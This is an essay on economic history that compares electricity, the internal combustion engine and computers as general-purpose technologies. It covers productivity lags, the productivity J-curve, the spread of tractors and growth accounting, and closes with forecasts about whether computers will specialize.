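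More recent work attributes even less of the delay to changes inside the factory. In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) used records for American counties and industries from 1890 to 1940 to compare industries that needed a lot of energy with those that needed little, in places nearer to and further from early hydroelectric plants. According to the abstract, electricity raised output per worker quickly, and the gains lasted. Changes in organization also followed quickly. This contradicts the usual story, but the two can be partly reconciled, since factories that got cheap power early may have adapted fast while most of the country was still waiting for it. If so, the national delay reflects how long power took to spread more than how long a typical owner took to learn to use it.

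Ristuccia and Solomou found only a modest link between the spread of electricity and productivity, so they dispute the size of the gain as well as its timing. Productivity did surge in the United States in the 1920s, but that is one country's experience and may not apply generally.

### Computers and the productivity statistics

In the summer of 1987, the MIT economist Robert Solow remarked that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This became known as the Solow paradox, or the productivity paradox. David reports that American total factor productivity grew by about 1.4 per cent a year from 1890 to 1966, but by only 0.04 per cent a year from 1966 to 1989. The personal computer did not bring a quick recovery, as growth was only 0.11 per cent a year between 1988 and 1996 on a somewhat different official measure.

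Economists offered three main explanations. Some thought that the statistics missed much of what computers did. An airline that takes bookings by telephone at any hour is more convenient for its customers, but the statistics do not count that convenience as extra output. Others thought that enthusiasts had oversold computers, or had forgotten how small a part of the economy's equipment they were. The economist Daniel Sichel estimated that hardware and software together added only about a quarter of a percentage point a year to growth between 1987 and 1993. David preferred the third, that the gains would be large but firms had to reorganize first. The three are compatible, and David accepted some of the first. Sichel's arithmetic can explain why computers had not yet done much for growth, but not why growth had collapsed.

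David's best evidence for the third explanation comes from how offices used personal computers. In the 1970s, firms began to buy machines built for one task, such as word processors for contracts and insurance forms. In the 1980s, the personal computer displaced them because it was more flexible. But that flexibility also created work, because writing a business letter now involved choices about format, file storage and backup, and someone had to keep the equipment running. Many firms also kept their mainframes and used personal computers as terminals for them, much as factory owners had kept their shafts after they bought motors. Documents looked better, but firms had hardly changed how they organized the work.

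In 1979, computers provided about half of one per cent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment. The share was 13.8 per cent in 1990 and, by David's projection, nearly 38 per cent in 1997. That rise took 18 years, compared with 25 for electric motors in factories. David thought this comparison exaggerated the difference, because the computer figures allow for improvements in quality and the motor figures don't. When he counted only the smaller motors that drove machines on the factory floor, their share grew by 26.2 per cent a year from 1899 to 1914, close to the 26.4 per cent a year for computers from 1979 to 1997.

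David himself thought matches like this one were "more likely than not" to be coincidences. Jack Triplett, another economist, objected that computers were getting cheaper far faster than electricity ever had, so the old timetable was no guide to the new one. David replied that the price of useful computing had fallen more slowly than the price of processing speed, because software grew to use the extra speed. His stronger reply was that the pace depends on how hard it is to change everything around the equipment, not on the equipment's price. A cheaper processor, for example, does not make it easier to persuade two departments to share their records.

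David was also more careful about what the comparison could predict than people who cite the dynamo as proof that a boom is due. In 1990 the comparison was a good reason not to give up on computers yet, but it didn't show that a surge had to come or that it would come on the dynamo's schedule. *Computer and Dynamo*, an early version of David's argument, already stressed that the path from one technology to the next depends on events along the way.

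American productivity did grow faster from about 1995 to about 2005, but growth then slowed again. Syverson (2022), in a talk on *The Productivity J-Curve*, reported that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries. In Australia, output per hour grew by 2.2 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 1.2 per cent a year from 2005 to 2021.

The evidence for the comparison with electricity is mixed. The surge supports David's case for patience, since anyone who had written computers off in 1990 would have been wrong within a decade. It seems disappointingly short, but the factory surge was short too. By Devine's figures, output per hour in manufacturing grew by about 5.6 per cent a year in the 1920s and about 2 per cent a year from 1929 to 1937, although the Depression makes the second figure hard to interpret.

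A more serious difficulty is that a good part of the measured productivity gain came from making computers and their components. Baily (2023), in a review of decades of productivity research, notes that a few industries account for much of the growth, and that high-tech manufacturing made a large contribution in the United States and Japan. If computing works as Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe, we should also expect large gains in the many industries that use computers.

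### The productivity J-curve

Part of the answer may be that national accounts record complementary investment badly. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) modelled this idea in *The Productivity J-Curve* and applied the model to American data.

Suppose a retailer takes a tenth of its staff off their normal work for a year to reorganize its warehouses around a new computer system. Statisticians count those staff hours as an input but do not count the new way of working as an output, because nobody has sold it, so the retailer's productivity seems to fall. In later years the retailer ships more goods with the same staff. Statisticians count the extra goods but not the earlier reorganization that helps to produce them, so productivity seems to grow faster than it does. On a graph, measured productivity dips below its true path and later climbs back, in the shape of a J.

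Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore expect official figures to understate growth in the early years of a general-purpose technology and to overstate it later. Their adjusted measure of total factor productivity was 11.3 per cent higher than the official one at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent higher at the end of 2017. Software accounted for most of the difference, and hardware for a smaller part.

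The correction makes computing look more productive, but it does little to explain why growth slowed after 2004. The gap widened from 11.3 to 15.9 per cent, which adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth over those thirteen years. The gap was already large in 2004, so the correction also raises growth in the earlier period, and the slowdown would remain.

The figures also show only the first half of the J. If firms had started to gain more from past investments than they were putting into new ones, the gap should have narrowed, but it was wider in 2017 than in 2004. Firms could still have been building up software and know-how that would pay off later, or some of the investment might never have paid off. David had warned that firms in a transition spend a lot exploring approaches that fail, and money wasted on reorganizing looks much the same as money invested well in the year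 it is spent.

### Does a slowdown have to come first?

Bekar and colleagues deny that the theory of general-purpose technologies predicts a slump followed by a surge, a belief many economists held by the 2000s. They trace the belief to David's work on electricity and to a group of models from the late 1990s, whose designers chose assumptions that would produce the slumps and surges they wanted to explain. In those models, only one general-purpose technology is in use at a time, and everyone recognizes it on arrival and can foresee its value over its whole life. It therefore makes sense for people to move from ordinary production into research all at once, so output falls. But nobody in 1950 could foresee the value of the computer, and several general-purpose technologies are usually in use together.

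Two of the three economists, Carlaw and Lipsey, built a different model in 2011, with several such technologies at different stages and people who cannot predict how any of them will turn out. Over many runs, they found no consistent link between the arrival of a technology and a slump or surge in the whole economy. One technology's early costs usually coincided with another's late gains. A visible effect appeared only when several technologies happened to be at the same stage, or when one was unusually powerful, as electricity probably was.

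A new technology can keep an economy growing without causing a surge. If firms keep adding machines of the same kind, each new machine adds less than the one before, and growth eventually stops. A new technology makes further investment worthwhile. Whether measured productivity rises, stays level or falls depends on how fast firms invest compared with how fast the technology improves, but in every case it is higher than it would have been with the same investment and no new technology.

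The historical record is also mixed. According to Bekar and colleagues, railways, iron steamships and biotechnology, like the laser, had no clear slump followed by a surge. They cite a study by Fulvio Castellacci, which found that industries close to information technology sped up when it arrived, while industries tied to older mass production slowed down. These changes would partly cancel out in a national average.

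I think Bekar and his co-authors are right about the slump, but users still face a delay. A factory owner who has to rebuild before a motor pays off must wait, whatever happens to national productivity figures. Forecasters often confuse the slump with the delay, and treat weak productivity growth as a sign that a technology is in its early phase. It is better to check whether users have changed how they work.

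### Software as a management technology

In *Software's Impact on Productivity*, the engineer and blogger Austin Vernon offers a different explanation for the delay, arguing that most software is not a general-purpose technology. In Vernon's account, a few talented people can turn a general-purpose technology such as steel or electricity into a product that other firms easily build into their own. A management technique such as the assembly line is much harder to adopt. It spreads mainly because the few firms that master it grow and drive the others out of business. Thousands of firms have made cars in the United States, but only a few managed to adopt the assembly line and compete.

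Vernon groups software with the assembly line because a programmer has to spell out a process in complete detail before a computer can carry it out. People leave a lot unsaid when they explain a job to each other. Teachers demonstrate this by asking children how to make a sandwich and following their instructions literally. If a child says to put peanut butter on the bread, the teacher puts the jar on the slice. Most firms have never described their own work in nearly enough detail, and the descriptions they do have are often wrong.

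The work that matters most to a firm is the hardest to buy software for. Vernon describes the Pullman Company, which made railway carriages, in 1916. Many of its 35 departments depended on one brass works, where seven managers could not keep up with the orders. Pullman replaced them with 47 clerks and a system of forms, and the cost of a carriage fell by far more than the clerks' wages, because the brass works had been delaying the departments that depended on it. Software companies mostly sell products for tasks that all firms share, such as accounting, but faster accounting would not have helped Pullman produce more carriages while the brass works was the bottleneck.

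Vernon's definition differs from the economists' and does not fit the history of electricity. Vernon writes that general-purpose technologies "spread like wildfire", but electric motors took about four decades to reach half of American factory power. Unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, changed management as much as equipment. A technology that forces its users to rethink their work is a good example of a general-purpose technology by the three usual criteria, so Vernon has mostly described complementary investment but given it a different name.

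The argument is still useful because it changes who we should expect to do the reorganizing. The factory owners David describes eventually rebuilt their own plants, but Vernon expects established firms to fail at this and be replaced by new firms designed around software. The gains arrive only as fast as the new firms take over the market, which can be very slow. Amazon started in 1994 and still had less than 10 per cent of American retail sales in 2020. Vernon was writing before generative AI came into wide use, and AI that can write software or pick up unstated knowledge might shorten the wait. But if Vernon is right about established firms, a long delay does not make them safe, because their competitors are using the time to grow.

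## What the internal combustion engine changed

Forecasters who compare computing with the internal combustion engine usually have in mind the engine of the 1920s, which powered cars, tractors and aircraft. For its first 25 years on the market, the engine instead stood in workshops, connected to the town's gas pipes, and drove machines such as printing presses and hoists. Few people could have predicted the later uses from these early ones. The later uses also depended on better roads, cheap oil and mass production, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to the engine itself.

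### An engine for small workshops

A steam engine burns its fuel under a separate boiler, which takes time to heat and uses fuel for as long as the owner wants steam. *Twilight of the Steam Age, Part 1*, an essay on the origins of the internal combustion engine, explains that steam engines suited factories that ran day and night, but not craftsmen who needed power now and then. Inventors tried for decades to build an engine that needed no boiler because it burned fuel inside its own cylinder, and many also had to find a fuel. Lawton, in *Some Early Internal Combustion Engines*, describes Samuel Brown, a London barrel-maker whose engines were pumping water by 1832. Brown had to make his own gas wherever there was no town supply. By 1860 most towns had laid gas pipes for lighting, so engine makers could use a fuel network that other people had paid for.

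Étienne Lenoir, a Belgian-born inventor in Paris, introduced the first commercially successful internal combustion engine in 1860. It looked much like a steam engine, but gas and air exploded on each side of the piston in turn. It converted only about 5 per cent of the fuel's energy into work, roughly the same as a small, simple steam engine, and it ran badly under load. Lenoir still sold about 500, almost all of three horsepower or less. Their owners used them to print, pump water, cut chaff and polish marble.

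In 1867 Nicolaus Otto, a former travelling tea salesman, and Eugen Langen, an engineer, exhibited an engine in Paris that was more than twice as efficient as Lenoir's. The explosion threw a heavy piston upwards, and the piston did its work on the way down, as air pressure pushed it back into the cylinder. But the violent recoil limited the engine to three or four horsepower. When the engineer Frederick Lanchester installed one on an upper floor, he had to put props under every floor below it.

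Sources disagree about how many engines Otto and Langen sold. Gas Engine Magazine's *International Combustion* credits Otto's firm alone with more than 5,000, while EBSCO's *Otto's Practical Internal Combustion Engine* gives a total of fewer than 5,000, almost half of them made by the British firm Crossley. Lawton reproduces a list of customers from an 1877 Crossley booklet. Of the 223 engines listed, 101 went to printers and 30 worked hoists. Cutlers, shoemakers and gold polishers bought a few each.

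*Twilight of the Steam Age* calls the internal combustion engine a classic disruptive innovation in Christensen's sense, because it started with small customers and later moved up to larger ones. The description is fair, though the engine was cheap only for people who needed very little power. Sanborn, in *Motive Power Appliances*, gives American output for a census year, probably 1900. Manufacturers made 18,531 internal combustion engines, averaging 9 horsepower, and 29,120 steam engines, averaging 76. By Sanborn's totals, an internal combustion engine cost about $300 and a steam engine about $960. Per horsepower, though, the internal combustion engine cost $34 and the steam engine $13, or about $21 with a boiler. Some forty years after Lenoir, internal combustion engines still made up only 7 per cent of the combined horsepower of the two kinds made that year.

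### Reuleaux's forecast

In 1875 Franz Reuleaux, a Prussian professor of mechanical engineering, predicted that small engines would rescue independent craftsmen from the factory. He reasoned in *The Economic and Social Significance of Gas Motors (1870s)* that only people with capital could buy a large steam engine, so work had concentrated around the engines they owned. Craftsmen could already afford woodworking machines and the like, but they lacked the power to drive them. A carpenter who could run a circular saw and a planing machine at a reasonable price could work as well at home as in a furniture factory. Reuleaux expected much the same for locksmiths, brush-makers and small weavers, though he thought spinning had already moved much further into factories.

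In some large cities, landlords rented out power to craftsmen who worked together in one building. Reuleaux objected that this crowded families into unhealthy rooms and brought back the old evil in a new form. He preferred small gas engines, which he called "the true power machines of the people".

Reuleaux had an interest in the engine's success. He was an old school friend of Langen's, advised the firm, and sat on the panel that gave its engine the grand prize in Paris. He also wanted to restore the traditional craft household, with its master, family and apprentices. His British translator evidently thought this would not interest English readers, and cut the discussion from seventeen pages to four.

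Bakers, printers, sawmills and makers of soda water all bought the engine, as Reuleaux had expected, but he was wrong about what it would do for them, because factories kept growing. The main reason, according to *Twilight of the Steam Age*, is that sharing a large engine had never been the only reason for factories. A furniture factory can also buy timber in bulk and give each worker a single task, which a carpenter with a gas engine at home can't do.

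Factory owners could buy small motors too. Electric motors eventually gave both craftsmen and factory owners the cheap power in small units that Reuleaux had wanted for craftsmen, and Devine describes how factory owners used it to rearrange whole buildings. Some small trades flourished in Germany in the following decades, but they included new ones, such as car repair and electrical work, while weaving slowly died out.

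The engine comparison encourages forecasts like this one. Reuleaux identified the basic operation, asked who could use it, and gave a good answer. But he wrongly assumed that these people would also gain ground on their competitors. To predict that, he needed to know why the factories were winning, which he could not have learned by studying engines.

### How the engine became light enough to move

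Otto built his four-stroke engine in 1876. On the first stroke, the piston moves out and draws in a mixture of fuel and air. On the second, it moves back and compresses the mixture. On the third, the mixture ignites and drives the piston out again. This is the only stroke that does useful work. On the fourth, the piston pushes out the burnt gas. Most of Otto's contemporaries were trying to get power from every stroke, as the better steam engines did, so a design that got power from only one stroke in four seemed like a step backward.

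The compression more than made up for the idle strokes, because a compressed mixture explodes with much more force. For the same power, the new engine weighed a third as much as its predecessor and needed a cylinder a fifteenth of the size. Scientific American's *The Origin of the Automobile Engine* (1967) calls Otto's invention "a good machine with a poor theory". Otto wrongly thought it worked so well because fuel and air formed layers in the cylinder, which softened the explosion.

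A vehicle has to carry its engine, so it needed a much lighter one than a workshop did. Gas Engine Magazine's *Pioneers of Power* reports that other engines in 1885 weighed about 1,000 pounds per horsepower, while a new one by Gottlieb Daimler, who had once managed Otto's factory, weighed less than 100. Daimler's engine turned 800 times a minute, compared with 180 for Otto's original, so a cylinder of the same size could fire many more times a minute. A five-horsepower engine would have weighed more than two tons at the old ratio but less than 500 pounds at Daimler's, which was light enough for a carriage. The engine also had to run on a liquid fuel that the vehicle could carry. In 1875 Reuleaux had mentioned kerosene engines only as a promising experiment.

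Aircraft needed a light engine more than any other machine did. Lawton describes how George Cayley, a Yorkshire baronet, sketched a fixed-wing aeroplane in 1799 and flew a full-sized, unpiloted glider in 1809. Cayley knew that manned flight would need an engine and that steam engines were too heavy. He tried gunpowder and hot air without success. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 with a petrol engine. A forecaster who knew Cayley's work could have predicted that a light enough engine would lead to aircraft, but there was little reason to expect such an engine to develop from the machines that printers were buying in the 1870s.

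In the First World War, armies used the engine in lorries, aircraft and, from 1916, tanks. Submarines ran on diesel engines at the surface. Merchant ships changed over more slowly. A ship can carry a heavy engine, so the new engine's main advantage, its low weight, mattered less at sea. Engineers also had to develop the diesel engine separately for ships, trains and cars.

### Tractors and horses

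Apart from their own strength, American farmers in 1900 had only draft animals and steam engines for power, and they used steam mostly for threshing. *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* puts the number of horses and mules on farms in 1910 at more than 24 million. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, traced how tractors replaced these animals over the next fifty years.

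| Year | Farms with a tractor | Farms with horses or mules | Tractors' share of farm horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 4% | about 93% | 11% |
| 1930 | 14% | 80% | 40% |
| 1940 | 23% | 72% | 65% |
| 1950 | 47% | 54% | 88% |
| 1959–60 | 72% | 31% | 97% |

The number of horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. By 1960 fewer than 3 million draft animals were left, and farmers had more than 4.5 million tractors. Horses disappeared from towns much sooner. Olmstead and Rhode cite estimates that the number of horses kept off farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925.

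Farm horses lasted longer because early tractors could not do all of the horses' work. The first petrol tractors were huge and modelled on steam ploughs. They could plough and harrow, but they could not weed between rows of growing plants, so a farmer who bought one still needed a team of horses. The Farmall of 1924 was the first tractor that could do all three jobs. It was also one of the first with a power take-off, a shaft that drives the machine the tractor is towing. Rubber tyres arrived in 1932, and within six years 95 per cent of new American tractors had them. As late as 1940, four out of five farms with a tractor still kept work animals.

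When tractors overtook horses depends on whether we count horsepower or farms. By 1940 tractors supplied almost two-thirds of farm horsepower, but fewer than a quarter of farms had one. The first tractors went mostly to larger farms, and a tractor can do the work of many horses.

Replacing horses and mules with engines freed land that had been used to feed them. A mature farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. In 1915 American farmers used 93 million acres to feed horses and mules, including those in cities and mines. By 1960 they needed only 5 million, and had also freed most of some 80 million acres of pasture. They used the land to produce more food, and Olmstead and Rhode think this almost certainly lowered farm prices and added to farmers' troubles between the wars. Farmers who never bought a tractor would have received the lower prices too.

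Tractors also saved labour. By 1944 they were saving 1.7 billion hours a year, including 760 million that farmers had once spent looking after animals. By 1960 the annual saving was at least 3.44 billion hours, equivalent to about 1.7 million workers. Steckel and White estimate that the number of people working on American farms peaked at 13 million in 1910. By Olmstead and Rhode's cautious estimate, the tractor accounts for 27 per cent of the fall in farm employment from 1910 to 1960. Their more generous assumptions would raise this to about 35 per cent. Most of the fall had other causes, including new harvesting machines and probably better-paid work in towns.

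Farmers reorganized their work around the tractor, as factory owners did around the electric motor. In a survey of tractor owners in North and South Dakota, 44 per cent had added land after buying one, by an average of 139 acres. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that there would have been at least 956,000 more farms in 1960 without the tractor. Yet the average farm still had about two workers, family and hired hands together, as it had in 1910. The tractor let a family work more land with less hired help. Reuleaux had hoped that small engines would help households go on working for themselves. In a way the tractor did this, but for fewer households, because each one that stayed needed more land.

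Farm equipment companies adapted well to the internal combustion engine. By 1939 the tractor industry employed more production workers than the rest of the farm equipment industry, and all the successful tractor makers except Ford had started in farm equipment. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that it was easier for these firms to learn to make engines than for car makers to learn what farmers needed. The farm equipment makers' success is a counterexample to Vernon's expectation that established firms will fail to adapt, although they only had to change their product, and Vernon was thinking of firms that must change how they work.

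### What the engine did, and what came with it

To judge how much of what cars, lorries and tractors did was due to the engine, we can ask what people would have used instead, as Bekar and colleagues do for electricity. Workshops had small steam engines and, before long, electric motors. Drivers could buy steam or electric cars, so horses would probably have disappeared from towns anyway, but more slowly. On farms, the alternatives were horses or steam tractors too heavy for most jobs. Pilots had no alternative. By this test, the engine made the least difference in the workshops where it started and the most in aviation.

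Changes that came long after the engine provide another check. Lorries' share of American freight between cities rose from 3.3 per cent in 1929 to 9.7 per cent in 1939, when the four-stroke engine was more than fifty years old. Lorries had improved, but a good part of the increase must be due to the better roads that Field describes. Those roads were a very large complementary investment, and governments paid for most of them.

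Mass production was a major reason the tractor's price fell, but it did not guarantee success to Ford, the firm best known for it. Between 1921 and 1940, Ford's share of the American car market fell from 56 to 19 per cent, while General Motors' rose from 12 to 48 per cent. Both companies sold cars with internal combustion engines. General Motors gained largely because its decentralized organization worked better than Ford's centralized one, which nobody could have predicted from the engine.

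The oil industry gained from every engine, whoever made it. Farmers had grown the feed for their horses but had to buy fuel for tractors, and the Horse Association of America blamed this loss of independence for many farm bankruptcies in the early 1920s. The complaint was exaggerated, since tractors took only about 6 per cent of farmers' spending even in 1955. But that year farmers spent $1.1 billion on fuel and oil for their tractors, compared with $0.7 billion on new tractors after trade-ins and similar deductions.

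Cars and lorries also did some of the work that people might credit to the tractor. In 1944 they saved American farmers about 1.5 billion hours of hauling and travel, nearly as much as the tractor saved in the fields and stables combined. We can credit the engine with both savings, but roads also contributed to the savings in hauling and travel.

### The engine's share of American growth

The economist Robert Gordon argues that four groups of "great inventions" drove the fast growth of American productivity from the 1920s to the 1960s. One group is the internal combustion engine and what followed from it, including motorways and supermarkets. Gordon did not measure each group's contribution, but Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017) did so for 1899 to 1941 in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*.

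One study estimated total factor productivity growth in 38 industries, after allowing for improvements in workers' skills, and multiplied each industry's figure by its share of the private economy. Productivity in transport equipment, which includes cars, grew by 4.7 per cent a year, but the industry made up only 1.6 per cent of the economy, so it added just 0.08 percentage points a year to national growth. Productivity in wholesale and retail trade grew by only 1.6 per cent a year, but the sector was large enough to add 0.22 points. The total for the whole private economy was 1.3 per cent a year.

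Bakker and colleagues then assigned industries to Gordon's four groups.

| Group | Industries counted | Share of total factor productivity growth, 1899–1941 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal combustion engine | Wholesale and retail trade, transport equipment, local transit | 24% |
| Electricity | Electric utilities, electrical machinery | 7% |
| Chemicals and oil | Oil and gas, chemicals, petroleum and coal products, rubber | 5% |
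| Entertainment and communication | Telephone, cinema and other shows | 3% |
| Everything else | The other industries | 62% |

On these figures, the engine contributed more than three times as much to productivity as electricity did. But wholesalers and shops account for 17 of the engine's 24 percentage points. Without them, its share falls to about 7 per cent, the same as electricity's.

Neither choice is clearly right. Shops gained from lorries and from customers who could drive to a bigger store, but also from better communications and from the larger stores themselves. Bakker and colleagues doubt that all of the improvement came from the great inventions. Local transit, which is also in the group, included electric trams, which did not depend on the engine. Farming is not in the group, though it provided about 6 per cent of productivity growth over the whole period and 11 per cent from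 1929 to 1941, when tractors were spreading. Fertilizer and pesticides helped as well, so it would be wrong to credit the engine with all of farming's contribution.

ITIF, an American think tank on technology policy, writes that one study found electricity and the engine together accounted for 30 per cent of US productivity growth from 1899 to 1941. ITIF does not name the study, but it is probably the one described here, because the dates match and the two shares in the table add up to 31 per cent. The figure is right for total factor productivity, but many readers will take "productivity" to mean output per hour of work. That grew by about 2.2 per cent a year, and the same gains account for only about 19 per cent of it. ITIF thinks the figure is probably too low because the economists could study only a narrow selection of industries, but the 38 industries they studied made up 78 per cent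 of the private economy. The missing tractors are a better reason to think the figure is too low. There is also good reason to think it is too high, since more than half of it comes from shops.

All four groups together provided 38 per cent of productivity growth. Their share rose from 29 per cent in the first decade of the century to 45 per cent in the years from 1929 to 1941. Most growth came from other industries, such as railways and food. Bakker and colleagues attribute this broad growth to a well-educated workforce, research, and competition that drove out inefficient firms. *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2019), the published version of their paper, adds that the great inventions were less dominant than the leading inventions of the British industrial revolution had been.

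Their estimates also weaken Field's claim that American productivity grew faster in the 1930s than at any other time on record. They put growth at 1.86 per cent a year from 1929 to 1941, 1.98 per cent from 1948 to 1960 and 2.21 per cent from 1960 to 1973. The 1930s figure, though still remarkable for a depression, is lower than Field's mainly because they allow more fully for rising education and for changes in the kinds of equipment firms used.

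This kind of accounting can miss spillovers, because it credits a gain to the industry where the gain appears. If lorries make a brickworks more productive, it credits the gain to brickmaking. Bakker and colleagues looked for spillovers by comparing industries. In the 1920s, manufacturing industries that added more electric motors per hour of work also tended to speed up more, but in the 1930s they did not. For the 1930s, they also tried a broader measure that combined electrical and transport equipment, and found a weak link among 19 manufacturing industries and none among 37 industries across the economy. Adding the spillovers they found within manufacturing raised the great inventions' share to about 50 per cent in the 1920s and 56 per cent in the 1930s.

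They advise caution about these results, since economists have no agreed way to measure spillovers. The test covers only nineteen industries, which is very few, and counts only the equipment that each industry owns. It therefore misses the benefit a shop gets when customers arrive in their own cars. The evidence gives little support to the claim that the engine had large spillovers, but it cannot rule them out.

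Bakker and colleagues also report that from 1974 to 2012, the industries that produce information technology added 0.43 percentage points a year to American productivity growth, more than half of the total outside farming. Makers of transport equipment had added only 0.08 points a year between 1899 and 1941. The periods and methods differ, and statisticians may have accounted more fully for improvements in computers than in cars. Still, the gap is so wide that the two technologies probably followed different patterns. Most of the gains economists credit to the engine appeared among its users, such as shops and farms, while a much larger share of computing's gains came from making the computers.

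## Engines are built for one job, computers are programmed for many

Internal combustion engines have driven printing presses, tractors, submarines and aircraft, but engineers had to design a different engine for each. A laptop can do a company's accounts in the morning and play films in the evening without any change to its hardware. Some engine exists for almost every job that needs one, so engines are general-purpose as a class. Computers are too, but an individual computer is also general-purpose because it can do many jobs.

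A new use can spread faster for computers than for engines because it can reach machines that people already own. Farmers who wanted an engine that could weed between rows had to wait for the Farmall and then buy one. Several writers have predicted that computers will specialize as engines did, and if they do, this advantage may be temporary.

### One machine, many programs

Machines with changeable instructions are older than computers. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) mentions the Jacquard loom of 1804, which wove whatever pattern its punched cards specified but could only weave. Early calculating machines were often just as narrow. Herman Hollerith's tabulator, used in the 1890 American census, counted people by category much faster than any other method, but it could not subtract, multiply or divide.

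In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that works on a long paper tape divided into squares. At each step the machine reads the symbol in one square, keeps or replaces it, and moves one square left or right. The machine has a limited number of internal states, and a fixed table of rules determines what it does based on its current state and the symbol it reads. One table makes a machine that adds, and another makes a machine that puts names in alphabetical order. So far, each job needs its own machine, as with engines.

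A table of rules is itself a string of symbols, so someone can write it on the tape. Turing used this fact to work out the rules for a single machine that reads such a description, looks up what the described machine would do next, and does it. This universal machine can add two numbers if the tape contains them and the rules for adding, or sort a list of names if the tape contains the list and the rules for sorting. Modern computers similarly keep their programs in memory along with the data. Edge's *The Destructive Wrath of the General Purpose Computer* points out that there is therefore no fundamental difference between a Mac and a PC.

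Turing's result is about what a machine can do in principle, given enough time and memory. A universal machine may need many steps to imitate one step of a purpose-built machine, so people can still have good reasons to build purpose-built machines. The result also applies only to handling symbols, so a computer can work out when a washing machine's valves should open but can't replace the valves themselves.

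Some engines were flexible in a more limited way. The owner of a gas engine in an 1870s workshop could connect it by belt to a printing press one day and a pump the next. But the engine only turned a shaft, and the owner had to buy both the press and the pump. The owner of a computer needs only another program to give it a new job. Once somebody has written the program, another copy costs almost nothing, whereas a tractor company has to build another engine for every tractor it sells.

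Jonathan Zittrain's essay in Zittrain and Hundt's *The Future of the Internet* describes how Steve Jobs introduced the iPhone in January 2007 as three products in one: a music player, a telephone and a device for using the internet. In July 2008 Apple opened a store for other developers' programs, which owners of the first model could also use. Their phones gained hundreds of uses with no change to the hardware, which did not happen with tractors.

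American farmers took some forty years to replace most of their horses with tractors, partly because each farm had to buy one. Cheap copying removes this cause of delay, which was important for engines, but not the delays that David found in offices.

### Varian's comparison with early engines

Hal Varian, an economist at Google, expected computers to develop much as engines had. In *Protecting the Internet*, a Boston Review forum on Zittrain's work, he wrote that the early petrol engine fitted carriages, tractors and aeroplanes, so inventors could try it in places nobody had foreseen. Engines later became more specialized, and he wrote that nobody today would think of putting a car engine into an aeroplane. (A few light aircraft do have engines adapted from cars, but only after extensive re-engineering.) Varian was therefore not surprised that personal computers were moving into niches such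 as cash registers and cash machines.

His own examples suggest the opposite. As Varian explains in the Boston Review essay, these machines contain a standard PC motherboard and operating system, connected to a specialized user interface. Engineers who wanted an aircraft engine to be lighter and run for hours at high power had to change the engine itself, but a cash register maker could buy the same computer as everyone else and specialize only the parts around it. That is probably a large part of why the register was cheap. Varian notes that the smallest shops could now afford technology that only the largest chains could buy twenty years earlier. If each kind of shop had needed its own processor design, small shops would probably have waited much longer.

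Manufacturers can also turn a general machine into a single-purpose one by blocking other people's programs. This worried Zittrain. Varian shared the worry but thought the manufacturers had a point, because someone can reprogram a PC used for games to attack other computers. He imagined thousands of infected phones calling the emergency number at once. Engines have no real equivalent to this kind of restriction. A games console's circuits could do a company's accounts, and only the maker's lock prevents it. The maker can also remove the lock, as Apple partly did with the iPhone in 2008. A count of single-purpose devices on the market is therefore poor evidence that computers are specializing as engines did.

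### The home motor and the smartphone

Donald Norman, a cognitive psychologist and former executive at Apple and Hewlett-Packard, made a similar forecast about home computers. In *The Invisible Computer*, Norman (1998) predicted that the personal computer would give way to "information appliances", simple devices that each did one job. He based the forecast partly on the history of the electric motor, which is similar enough to the engine for the same reasoning to apply. McClellan (1998) gives Norman's version of that history in *Designs on a PC-free future*. When electric motors first went on sale for the home, a family bought one motor and attachments for jobs such as mixing food and sewing. By 1998 a typical home had many motors, but people thought of them as food mixers and sewing machines.

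The blog post *Techonology Ignored* (2009) describes one of these early products, a five-pound Home Motor sold by Sears, Roebuck, the American mail-order company. The company's 1918 catalogue offered it as a source of all the power a modern family needed, with attachments that included an egg beater, a fan, a mixer, a grinder and a buffer. The idea lasted until at least 1927. Gizmodo reproduces pictures from an electrical show that year, where one motor could slice potatoes, knead dough and, with another attachment, clean the silver.

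Norman thought that the personal computer had the same weakness as the Home Motor. In *What's Wrong with the PC?* (1998), a chapter of his book, he compared using one machine for everything to cooking everything over an open fire with a knife, a fork, a spoon and one saucepan. Campers do it, but people have good reasons for filling their kitchens with other tools. A machine for everyone also has to include every feature that anyone might want. Microsoft Word had 311 commands in 1992 and 1,033 in 1997. Norman blamed this growth partly on the industry's need to sell new versions to people who were happy with the old one.

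Norman's model of a good computer was the display in some cars that shows how far you can drive on the remaining fuel. It multiplies the fuel level by the car's recent fuel use and shows the driver one useful number. The driver never has to think about the computer. Norman accepted that people would need a lot of these specialized devices but saw no problem in that, since they already bought only the household appliances they wanted.

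Norman told McClellan that some people at Microsoft had said his forecast was wrong, because the trend was towards general-purpose machines, while others had said he was right and offered him Windows CE, the company's operating system for small devices. In *The visible problems of the invisible computer*, Andrew Odlyzko (1999), a mathematician at AT&T, agreed that information appliances would multiply but doubted the benefit, arguing that getting the coffee pot, the car and the fridge to work together would create a new layer of complexity.

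Norman was right about the chips. A Wilson Quarterly review of the book noted that special-purpose computers were already more common than people realized, in pocket calculators, organizers and video cameras. They have since spread to thermostats, toothbrushes and most parts of a car, and their owners rarely think of them as computers. Many of these specialized products, though, contain a small general-purpose processor that runs one program, much like the PC inside Varian's cash register, so their designers did not have to invent a new kind of computer.

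Norman was wrong about many of the appliances, because they merged into the smartphone. The Edge essay lists calculators, radios, voice recorders, pagers, calendars, cameras, music players, handheld games and satellite navigation among the gadgets that the phone absorbed. Phones now also do the jobs of several of Norman's own examples. McClellan mentions a wall display for weather and traffic, and a handheld Hewlett-Packard scanner that could send documents by email. In *Appliances of the Future*, Norman (2002) imagined a traveller pointing a handheld translator at a foreign sign and reading the translation on its screen.

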